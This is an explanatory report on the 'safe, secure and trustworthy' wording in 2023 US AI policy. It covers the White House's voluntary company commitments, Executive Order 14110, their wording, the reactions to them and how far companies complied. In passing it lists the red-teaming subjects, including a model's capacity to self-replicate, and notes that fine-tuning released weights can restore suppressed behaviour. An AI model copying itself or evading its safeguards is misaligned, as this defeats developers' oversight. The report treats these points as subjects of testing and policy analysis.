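# The "safe, secure and trustworthy" formula in 2023 US AI policy

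## What is the "safe, secure and trustworthy" formula, and where did it come from?

President Joe Biden's White House organised its 2023 policy on artificial intelligence (AI) around the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Officials used this formula, and its noun form "safety, security, and trust", both as a slogan and to classify measures, such as testing models before release or labelling AI-made images, under one word or another. The formula appeared in two documents, a list of promises by AI companies in July 2023 and an executive order that October. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This raised the question of whether classifying the measures under separate words had made it easy for a later government to keep those marked "security" and drop those marked "safety".

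The companies' voluntary commitments came first. On 21 July 2023, in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to them. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The text they accepted, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments in three groups. Above the list, the White House stated a duty for each group: companies should make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public, build systems that "put security first", and "do right by the public and earn the people's trust".

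The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) followed on 30 October, under the title "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". It set out eight principles, covering workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy as well as safety and security. Unlike the July text, which was about what companies would do, the order consisted mostly of tasks for federal agencies, many with deadlines counted in days from the signing.

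### What each document could compel

The July commitments were voluntary public statements of intent. No statute backed them, and the text set no fines and named no inspector. The White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and Biden said that managing the risk would take new laws, regulations and oversight. The companies intended the commitments to stay in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

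A company that broke its pledge might still face a penalty. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, could act on a broken pledge. The FTC can challenge statements that mislead consumers, and it had already brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for transferring European data to the United States. Senior people from each AI company had affirmed the commitments at the White House, and several companies had repeated them on their websites. Kelley Drye conceded that verbs such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies a lot of leeway. The better targets were promises definite enough to check, such as the promise to test models internally and externally. Because the offence would be deception, a company that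 openly dropped a promise would presumably be much harder to act against than one that left it on its website and ignored it.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide for members of Congress. Within those limits, a president can direct the executive branch without waiting for Congress to vote. An order affects private companies less directly. To get reports from the companies building the most powerful AI models, Biden had to instruct the Secretary of Commerce to require them under the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the government make demands of industry for the national defence.

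A valid executive order has the force of law only until Congress, a court or a president undoes it. Presidents are generally free to repeal their predecessors' orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains. It gives the example of a rule requiring federal contractors to tell their employees that the law does not oblige them to join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed the rule in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009. Trump likewise revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, and the White House formally notified Congress of the revocation in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

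The July commitments were weaker than the executive order but harder for a new administration to cancel. A president could not repeal them because no president had issued them, and whether they survived depended on what sixteen companies chose to do.

### What the words mean

Neither document defines the three words, so readers had to rely on their ordinary meanings. Section 3 of the White House order contains 33 definitions, from "agency" to "watermarking", but none for "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy".

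A car illustrates how the three words ordinarily differ. It is safe if the brakes hold on a wet road and the airbag does not go off by itself. It is secure if a thief cannot start it and a hacker cannot get into its software. Governments also use "secure" more broadly, to cover a driver who uses the car as a weapon. The car is trustworthy if a buyer has good reasons to rely on it, such as an accurate mileage reading, published crash tests and a manufacturer that admits faults. These categories overlap, since a hacker who disables the brakes uses a security flaw to cause a safety failure.

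The same distinctions apply to AI. A medical chatbot that invents a dose is a safety problem, even if nobody intended harm. A thief who copies the model is a security problem, and so is a customer who uses it to write malicious software. In Washington, "security" is often short for national security. Biden put both senses under one heading in July, asking companies to protect their models from cyber threats and to manage "the risks to our national security". Trust is the least precise of the three terms. In the July text, that heading covers the labelling of AI content, public reporting, bias, privacy, and the use of AI for public benefit. These concern how a company treats the public more than any one property of a system.

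Some technical terms, such as red-teaming, come up under all of these headings. In the order, the White House defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, most often by dedicated teams that adopt an adversary's methods. A red team might spend days trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and record what worked so that the developer can fix the weakness. The flaws include discriminatory outputs and behaviour the developer did not foresee, as well as the risk of misuse, so one exercise can produce findings that belong under any of the three words.

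Model weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine what it produces in response to an input. A large model has billions of them, and finding good values through training is expensive. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge or safeguards, which is why officials cared so much about theft. In its fact sheet of 21 July 2023, held in an online archive of AI policy as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

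Watermarking and provenance let people find out whether AI made a picture, a recording or a text. Watermarking means embedding information in the output itself, typically in a form that is difficult to remove, so that someone can later verify where the output came from. For example, a developer can add a faint pattern to an image's pixels that software can detect but people can't see. Provenance is the broader idea of a piece of content's history, meaning what made it and what anyone has changed since. A developer can also record that history outside the image, for instance in a signed note attached to the file. The order defines watermarking but not provenance, although it uses the word "provenance" in its definition of watermarking. In the July text, the White House asked that the mark identify the service or model that created the content, but said it need not identify the user.

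### The wording before July 2023

The federal government used all three words in other combinations well before 2023. For example, on 3 December 2020, near the end of his first term, Trump signed *Executive Order 13960* (2020), "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government". The fourth of its nine principles for agencies that use AI is "Safe, secure, and resilient". This principle requires agencies to ensure the safety, security and resiliency of their AI applications. It elaborates only on resilience, in the face of systematic vulnerabilities, "adversarial manipulation, and other malicious exploitation", and does not explain what safety adds to security.

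Trump's 2020 order already used "safe" and "secure" together in one of its nine principles, and "trustworthy" in its title to describe the whole. It covered only agencies' own AI, including systems they bought, and excluded defence and national security systems, research and development, and AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. It placed no duty on companies that built AI for the public. The order matters as a source of the 2023 vocabulary, but it contributed very little to the 2023 measures.

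"Trustworthy AI" remained the general name for the subject. In September 2022, a House subcommittee held a hearing on how to design, test and deploy AI responsibly. The hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Trustworthy AI* (2022), used the phrase as its title and listed bias among the topics for discussion.

The fullest account of what the adjective meant came in January 2023 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a guide for organisations that build or use AI. In the chapter titled *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST listed seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

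- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST defined its terms, unlike the White House later that year. Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. NIST took this definition from an international standard and pointed to transport and healthcare as fields to learn from. It listed practical safety measures, including simulation, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour. A secure system maintains its "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" by preventing unauthorised access and use. The usual security concerns are theft of models or training data, poisoned training data, and inputs an attacker has designed to fool the system. NIST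 treated resilience, the ability to return to normal after an unexpected event, as part of security, which also covers avoiding and responding to attacks.

None of this yet put the three words together. The closest precursors came from a meeting on 4 May 2023 between Vice President Kamala Harris, senior officials and the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. That morning's fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (White House, 2023), said companies had a basic responsibility to make sure their products were "safe" before release. It also called for "responsible, trustworthy, and ethical innovation". The readout issued after the meeting (White House, 2023) changed "safe" to "safe and secure". *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023) warned that AI could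 make threats to "safety and security" much worse, violate privacy and civil rights, and erode "public trust" and confidence in democratic government. That warning, a single sentence in the original, mentioned safety, security and trust in the same order as the later formula.

The meeting's agenda points in the same direction as the two words added to the press document, which would be weak evidence on their own. According to the White House readout, officials and executives discussed three areas: the need for companies to be more transparent, the ability to evaluate the "safety, security, and efficacy" of AI systems, and the protection of those systems from malicious actors. Evaluation roughly matches what the White House listed under safety in July, protection from attack matches security, and transparency matches much of trust. The July fact sheet in AGORA records that, at the companies'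 request, the White House also hosted a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices.

The third word still varied on 21 July. The commitments are titled "Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI", but the sentence introducing the list of eight says they promote "safe, secure, and transparent" AI, and the fact sheet also has "transparent". Biden used "trustworthy" in his speech. Microsoft's statement *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) also uses it, and describes the commitments as "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration", which is decent evidence that the wording came from the government. Plausibly, the drafters began with transparency, a main topic in May, then switched to the broader and more familiar "trustworthy" but missed some instances. The only evidence for this is the wording itself, and two offices working from different drafts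 could have produced the same inconsistency.

### From umbrella to third item

By October the third term was "trustworthy", but it was used differently than in NIST's framework. There, trustworthiness is the overall category, and a system must be safe, as well as secure and resilient, among other things, to count as trustworthy. In NIST's diagram, validity and reliability form the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency run alongside all of them. Under this scheme, "safe, secure, and trustworthy" is an odd phrase because it lists the overall category alongside two of its requirements.

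The formula makes sense only if "trustworthy" covers just what "safe" and "secure" leave out, and the July commitments more or less use it that way. They place NIST's safety and security characteristics under those headings, and accountability and transparency, privacy, and fairness mostly under trust. The remaining two characteristics have no heading of their own. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, appears as a research topic under safety. Validity and reliability, which NIST treats as the foundation for the other characteristics, appear mainly in a promise to report a model's limitations. A chatbot's frequent errors don't clearly fall under any of the three words, although most users would call them the first reason not to trust it.

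The noun form shifts the meaning a little further. Trustworthiness is about whether a system deserves to be relied on, while trust is an attitude people can have even towards things that don't deserve it. The White House clearly meant deserved trust when it wrote that companies must "earn the people's trust", but the heading refers to the public's attitude, whereas the NIST framework refers to the system's qualities.

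NIST wrote that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and gave "highly secure but unfair systems" as an example of a bad result. On that view, a system that lacks safety cannot be called trustworthy. When the formula lists "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" as equals, an official could remove one and the sentence would still read well. This difference in wording does not determine policy, however. NIST also acknowledged that the characteristics trade off against one another and that not all of them apply in every setting, so using "trustworthy" as the umbrella term never guaranteed equal attention to each characteristic.

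The older meaning also survived. The order told NIST to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems", starting with a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. NIST had defined "trustworthy" as a whole that included safety and security, but in these instructions it was one of three terms. The order's first principle leaves out the title's third term and is only that AI "must be safe and secure". It covers the labelling of AI content, which had been a trust measure in July.

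### Who took up the phrase

The White House meant the wording to spread to other countries. By the time it announced the July commitments, it had consulted twenty other countries about them. It wanted the commitments to support the Hiroshima Process, the discussions on AI that Japan was leading in the G7 group of large democracies. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order, the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) welcomed two documents from that process: the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Both have the stated aim "to promote safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide". According to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, former White House special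 adviser on AI Ben Buchanan said that the code was "built heavily upon" the company commitments. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* used both the adjectives and the nouns "safety, security, and trustworthiness", and in 2024 G7 ministers put the phrase into an action plan on AI at work.

The UN General Assembly followed on 21 March 2024, when it adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024), without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other member states backed the text, as UN DESA reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Kraus noted that China was among the supporters. A phrase that can satisfy both Washington and Beijing probably commits neither to very much, and the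 resolution tied it to development goals and human rights, which are only loosely related to red-teaming and stolen model weights. In the United States, the formula moved closer to defence with Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024, whose title ends "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". The G7 dropped this language soon afterwards. At their 2025 summit in Alberta, with Trump back in office, the leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, by Kraus's count, does not contain the word "safety".

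## What did companies promise under safety, security and trust in 2023?

Companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023, two under safety, two under security and four under trust. Each promise is a single sentence followed by a longer explanation. Most of the definite obligations are in the explanations, which sometimes require less than the promise itself. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later divided the eight promises into 30 smaller items to score the companies. They had to write the pass criteria themselves because the White House had supplied none.

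### Who signed and which models counted

Companies signed in three rounds:

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI
- July 2024: Apple

*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023) contains line-by-line comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, Tim Fist judged that the first seven companies included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build the most advanced models. Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, noted that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were missing. Apple signed a year later, after launching its Apple Intelligence product, but xAI never joined.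 The September group was more mixed, including Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software.

Under the July rule, promises about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. The chatbots that people were using that summer were therefore exempt, as was any later model that only equalled GPT-4. Fist added that specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth also seemed to be exempt.

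The White House did not say how to measure "overall more powerful", for example by a test score or an amount of computing. It also left unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each new release. If it meant July 2023, the rule would cover more and more models as the industry moved past GPT-4, whereas if it meant the release day, the rule would only cover a model more powerful than every other model on the market.

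The July rule would have had little effect on most of the September signatories, since they were not building models more powerful than any before them. This is presumably why the White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

Only the September rule covers IBM's Granite 3.0, for example. IBM (2024) introduced it as its "most advanced family of AI models to date", which puts it above IBM's earlier models. But IBM compared the main version, which has eight billion weights, with Meta and Mistral models of similar size, and did not present it as stronger than the best in the industry.

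When the White House widened the scope in September, it also softened the wording. It added that companies should attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations", so a company could plausibly cite a customer's contract as a reason to withhold information. In a new introductory sentence, it recognised that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI. But every company still made the same eight promises. Wang and colleagues objected that this left some companies that largely do not develop models with a promise to guard model weights.

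It's unclear which companies accepted the wider rule. The White House did not state in September whether the first seven had switched to it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that Apple had signed but did not specify which version it signed.

Neither version set an expiry date. If no regulation ever replaced the commitments, the companies' stated intention was to keep their promises indefinitely.

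### Safety

The first safety commitment is to red-team new models, using both company staff and outsiders. The companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" programme of testing for every major public release within scope, with help from independent experts. They also promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a system making it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon
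- cyber capabilities, such as helping someone find and exploit flaws in software
- the effects of tool use and of interaction with other systems, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The list is fairly specific about what to look for. In the cyber item, the White House acknowledged that some dangerous-looking abilities might belong in a product because defenders can use them too. Some evidence supported the chemical item. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that researchers had already inverted the goal of an AI tool for discovering medicines and found thousands of potential chemical weapons.

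Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the items on tool use and self-replication. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), she said they did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She suspected they came from hype about language models becoming autonomous and taking over, and suggested that Nvidia and IBM might be absent because they did not engage in such hype. Both companies signed in September, when the text still listed self-replication, which counts against her explanation. Their signatures do not show whether self-replication belonged on the list, especially since the September text let companies skip subjects irrelevant to their models.

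The commitment is much less specific about what a company must do after a test, and it does not require a company to delay a release if the testers find something dangerous. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, identified two practical gaps. The companies did not promise to brief senior staff on the results before deciding whether to release a model. They also did not promise to let outside experts test the version to be released, so the experts might see only an earlier one that changes during further training.

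The testing commitment sets no deadline, although the White House fact sheet places testing before release, as does the general duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them. The commitment covers only "major public releases" and doesn't define "major". A company that used a powerful model only internally would not need to red-team it under this promise.

In the same explanation, companies also agreed to advance research on AI safety, including interpretability and ways to make systems harder to misuse, and to publicly disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures.

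The second safety commitment is to "work toward" sharing information among companies and governments about trust and safety risks, attempts to get around safeguards, and dangerous or emergent capabilities. Emergent capabilities are abilities that appear in a model without anyone having planned them. The text clearly requires only that each company establish or join a forum for developing shared standards, which "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats. A company could therefore meet this requirement without telling anyone it had discovered that its model helps people make weapons.

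Ee and O'Brien reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of advanced models, five days after the White House announcement. Amazon, Inflection and Meta were not founding members, though Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Ee and O'Brien also thought the White House's public endorsement might ease companies' worries about antitrust law, which can cause problems for competitors that cooperate.

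### Security

Under security, companies first promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They agreed to limit access to employees whose jobs require it, run a "robust insider threat detection program", and store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". An insider-threat programme looks for employees or contractors who might steal or leak the weights, for instance by watching for unusual downloads.

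These are recognisable security practices, but the insider-threat programme only has to be consistent with how a company protects its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. A company that guards its trade secrets badly could guard its weights equally badly and still meet this part of the promise. Fist warned that, especially in security, doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk. He wanted companies to have a way to prove they had met particular commitments.

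Companies also had commercial reasons to do much of this. Fist put the cost of training a leading model in 2023 at tens of millions of dollars, and the text describes weights as "core intellectual property" rather than as something dangerous. But according to Ee and O'Brien, National Security Agency head Paul Nakasone had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, and the government had already briefed those companies on cybersecurity. Bill Drexel of CNAS thought that newer companies in particular might underestimate the Chinese effort. On that view the promise was still useful, because a company that protects its weights only up to their commercial value may do too little against a foreign intelligence service.

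The commitment on model weights covers theft and leaks, and leaves companies free to publish their weights on purpose. In the fact sheet, which AGORA reproduces, the White House wrote that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called this line a "gaping hole". The list of commitments lacks even that condition. Meta, one of the signatories, had released Llama 2 in the same week as the announcement, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Anyone with the weights can use fine-tuning, a short round of additional training, to bring back behaviour that the developer suppressed.

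Ee and O'Brien suggest why the companies did not address this. Supporters of open release argue that it makes developers more accountable and lets many people look for safety problems, while opponents worry about misuse. Meta had published the weights of some of its most advanced models, and most of the other signatories were more reluctant to do so. Meta would probably not have signed a stricter promise, or would at least have needed an exception.

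The other security commitment is to reward outsiders who report flaws. A company can set up bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, or add its AI systems to a bug bounty programme it already runs for ordinary software. It's easy to check whether such a programme exists, but the companies did not promise a minimum reward or a deadline for fixing reported flaws.

The value of a vulnerability report also depends on whether the company hosts the model or lets people download it. Michael Depp of CNAS explained that a company running a model on its own servers can protect every user with one change. With a downloadable model such as Llama 2, each user would have to install the fix, so a badly handled report might mostly inform attackers.

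### Trust

In the first trust commitment, companies agreed to help people recognise AI-generated audio and visual content through watermarking, provenance data or both. They also agreed to provide tools for checking whether their own system made a particular item, and to work with industry and standards bodies on a common technical framework.

The explanation narrows this promise. It exempts content that is easy to tell apart from reality and content designed to be recognisable as AI-made, such as an assistant's default voice. The promise applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one. It also does not cover text, although the White House fact sheet referred broadly to users knowing "when content is AI generated".

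Withers called the omission of text a missed opportunity, since the most powerful systems of the time mostly produced text. Ee and O'Brien added that text-based disinformation campaigns would remain a concern. They acknowledged that text is technically hard to watermark, but could not tell whether that was why it was left out. The technical explanation gets support from Withers, who noted that people can usually defeat a watermark by changing the content, and that with text they need only paraphrase it. Images have the same weakness to some extent, so the strength of this promise depends largely on the meaning of "robust", which the White House did not define.

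The sixth commitment, on public reporting, is probably the most precise of the eight. Companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should contain:

- the safety evaluations the company carried out, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them
- significant performance limitations that affect what people should use the model for
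- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model was fit for release

An outsider can compare a report with this list and see what is missing. Companies still decide how much to test and how fully to describe the results, so a company that ran only two weak evaluations could report both and satisfy the first item. As Wang and colleagues observed, this is also the only commitment that requires companies to make evidence public. A company might keep the others without giving outsiders any way to confirm it.

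The seventh commitment is the vaguest. In its headline, companies promise to prioritize research on societal risks, particularly bias, discrimination and privacy. In the explanation, they "commit generally" to strengthening their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content), advancing AI safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing risks. Wang and colleagues asked what would count as enough progress on privacy or enough protection for children. Protecting children could involve tasks as different as stopping a model from generating sexual images of them and monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

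In the AI Now Institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*, Amba Kak, the research group's executive director, noted that companies had promised to "research" privacy and bias although robust bodies of research on both already existed. According to the fact sheet, companies would also roll out AI that mitigates these dangers, but the commitment itself is less definite and mentions only "working to proactively manage the risks of AI".

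In the final commitment, companies promised to develop and deploy advanced AI "to help address society's greatest challenges". The explanation narrows this to supporting research and development on problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats. Companies would also support education and training for students and workers and help citizens understand the technology. The commitment includes no sums of money, targets or dates. Almost any large AI company could point to a medical research project and a free online course, so this promise would rarely require a company to change its plans.

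### Measures under more than one heading

The White House did not keep to its own classification. Several measures sit under one heading in the list of eight while the same documents describe them in terms of another:

| Measure | Heading in the list | Overlap with another heading |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Safety | The fact sheets call it "security testing" |
| Sharing best practices | Safety | Part of the security duty stated above the list |
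| Rewards for reporting flaws | Security | The flaws include "unsafe behaviors" |
| Publishing test results | Trust | Part of the safety duty stated above the list |
| AI safety research | Safety | Promised again under trust |
| Reducing bias and discrimination | Trust | A red-teaming subject under safety |
| Using AI against cyber threats | Trust | An aim that belongs to security |

The first overlap had the widest reach, because many people learned of the commitments from the fact sheet or from news based on it. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), an Associated Press report, said that companies had committed to "security testing". The White House used the same words again in September, so officials had not corrected the July wording. The phrase suits tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological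 weapons, but it is an odd description of tests for racial bias or for whether a model can copy itself without permission.

Ee and O'Brien interpreted the emphasis on safety and security as giving prominence to national security. They contrasted this with NIST's framework, where such concerns often appear alongside privacy and fairness, and identified biosecurity and cybersecurity as the priorities under safety. The main safety measure in 2023 therefore already had a security name and largely a security purpose. This made no practical difference to the signatories, because each company accepted all eight promises and the headings had no legal effect. It would matter only to someone who later chose measures by their heading.

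The name of the third group also varied, with both "trustworthy" and "transparent" in use in July. By September the White House had changed the fact sheet to "trustworthy" but left "transparent" in the list. "Transparent" describes labelling AI content and publishing reports well, but it doesn't suit research on bias or projects against climate change. "Trust" is broad enough to cover all four, though it fits the climate projects only loosely. In his July speech, Biden described labelling, bias, privacy and child protection as the duty to earn trust, then introduced society's greatest challenges separately with "and finally".

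### Reactions in 2023

Almost no one argued that the commitments were sufficient. Scharre called them "a valuable first step" that must lead to binding regulations. Depp noted that the administration's flurry of activity on AI had mostly produced nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, and thought going further would take action by Congress. EPIC (2023), a privacy group, also asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. Commentators mainly disagreed about whether voluntary promises were worth having in the meantime.

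In ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023), Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that governments can create and refine "soft law", such as these voluntary commitments, much faster than legislation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote on Twitter that even voluntary efforts help organisations learn how to structure themselves for AI governance, as VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* reported. Paul Barrett of New York University welcomed the principle of testing models thoroughly before problems emerge among the public, but still wanted Congress to legislate promptly on transparency and privacy.

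Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the fullest defence of the promises in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023). She accepted that critics could easily call them weak, vague and late, but thought they might be the strongest steps available in the United States, where party politics often blocks legislation. She expected the testing and reporting to produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence when investigating a company. Her argument differs from Kelley Drye's argument that a broken promise could itself be deceptive, because the documents could be useful even if a company had kept its promises.

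Nonnecke also preferred voluntary disclosure because it avoids constitutional challenges. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, because the law compelled speech. A law forcing AI companies to open up their data and models might face the same challenge and spend years in litigation.

This is a good argument for voluntary disclosure in general, but Nonnecke overstated how much disclosure the companies had promised. She credited them with investing in tools that would give auditors and researchers access to data and models, which the commitments do not promise. The tools in the commitments check whether a company's system made a given piece of content, and the bounties reward people for reporting flaws without guaranteeing them special access.

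Tech Brew had quoted Nonnecke among the sceptics less than a week before her article appeared. She said that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded", and that recent cuts to trust and safety teams gave further reason for doubt. The two positions are compatible if she judged the promises strong by American standards but weak by those of the European Union, which was close to passing a comprehensive AI law.

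Critics on the left and right used similar language. Bender said there were "no teeth here" and that the government should regulate in the public interest, not compromise with companies. Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the commitment was "toothless" and that everything would continue much as normal. According to O'Brien and Miller, James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media was doubtful because many technology companies do not live up to voluntary pledges to act responsibly. The two reporters also wrote that the commitments called for outside oversight but did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

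Kak objected to the process as much as the result. She argued that closed-door talks with companies produce a list of problems that are "comfortable to business as usual" and leave out matters such as competition. In her view, a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would almost certainly not take on voluntarily, because those issues might threaten their business models. The text partly supports her argument. Its definite promises, such as guarding valuable model weights and describing what a product can do, are mostly things a company already has commercial reasons to do. Red-teaming for weapons risks is harder to explain this way, although the text also presents it as essential for building successful products.

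O'Brien and Miller reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported a "licensing regime for highly capable models", which went beyond anything in the commitments. Some experts and smaller competitors suspected that strict rules would benefit the largest companies, which could most easily afford to comply.

Ee and O'Brien left open whether the commitments would become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. Legislators can use a list of promises as a starting text, but they can also conclude from it that the problem is already being handled. In September the White House, which was by then drafting the executive order, called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

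## Did the companies keep their promises under each heading?

Judging by what they had published by the end of 2024, the companies kept the trust promises best, the safety promises second best and the security promises worst. This ranking comes from Wang and colleagues, who were the first to score the commitments comprehensively. They scored what companies disclosed, which is a poor measure of how well a company guards its secrets, so the security result is the hardest to interpret.

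### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 excerpts from the commitments into a yes-or-no question and answered it for all 16 companies, making 480 judgements. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company largely controlled its score through what it chose to publish. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

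Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The researchers call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final answers were "yes", so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. All four then discussed the items on which the two scorers disagreed. They attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording and to doubts about how the commitments applied to each company.

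The standard was strict in some places and generous in others. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

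### Scores by heading

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Adding up the released scores by heading gives 64% for trust, 46% for safety and roughly 25% for security.

| Heading | Commitment | Mean score | Most often met (of 16) | Least often met (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Red-teaming | 35% | Testing by outsiders: 8 | Covering all the listed risks: 2 |
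| Safety | Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum: 16 | Sharing with government: 2 |
| Security | Protecting model weights | 17% | Cybersecurity for weights: 4 | Insider-threat programme: 1 |
| Security | Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing programme: 7 | New bounties or prizes: 4 |
| Trust | Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Marking images: 15 | Marking audio: 14 |
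| Trust | Public reporting | 64% | Describing capabilities: 16 | Publishing safety evaluations: 5 |
| Trust | Research on societal risks | 55% | Safety research: 12 | Empowering trust and safety teams: 2 |
| Trust | Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research: 9 | Helping citizens understand AI: 0 |

Under safety, companies did best on the easiest item, joining a forum. All 16 got the point because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body within NIST. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. They were also the only two to show that their red-teaming covered every subject on the White House's list. Amazon, for example, had tested for security, privacy and fairness problems, but the researchers found no evidence that it had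 tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use.

The 92% average for watermarking is inflated because half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks by default. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple scored zero, and Stability AI did not get the point for audio.

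A missing document is stronger evidence of a broken promise under public reporting than under the other headings, because this was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. Only five published safety evaluations, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. A score of zero still does not prove a breach, because the July 2023 rule covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and many of the flagship models that the researchers scored probably were not.

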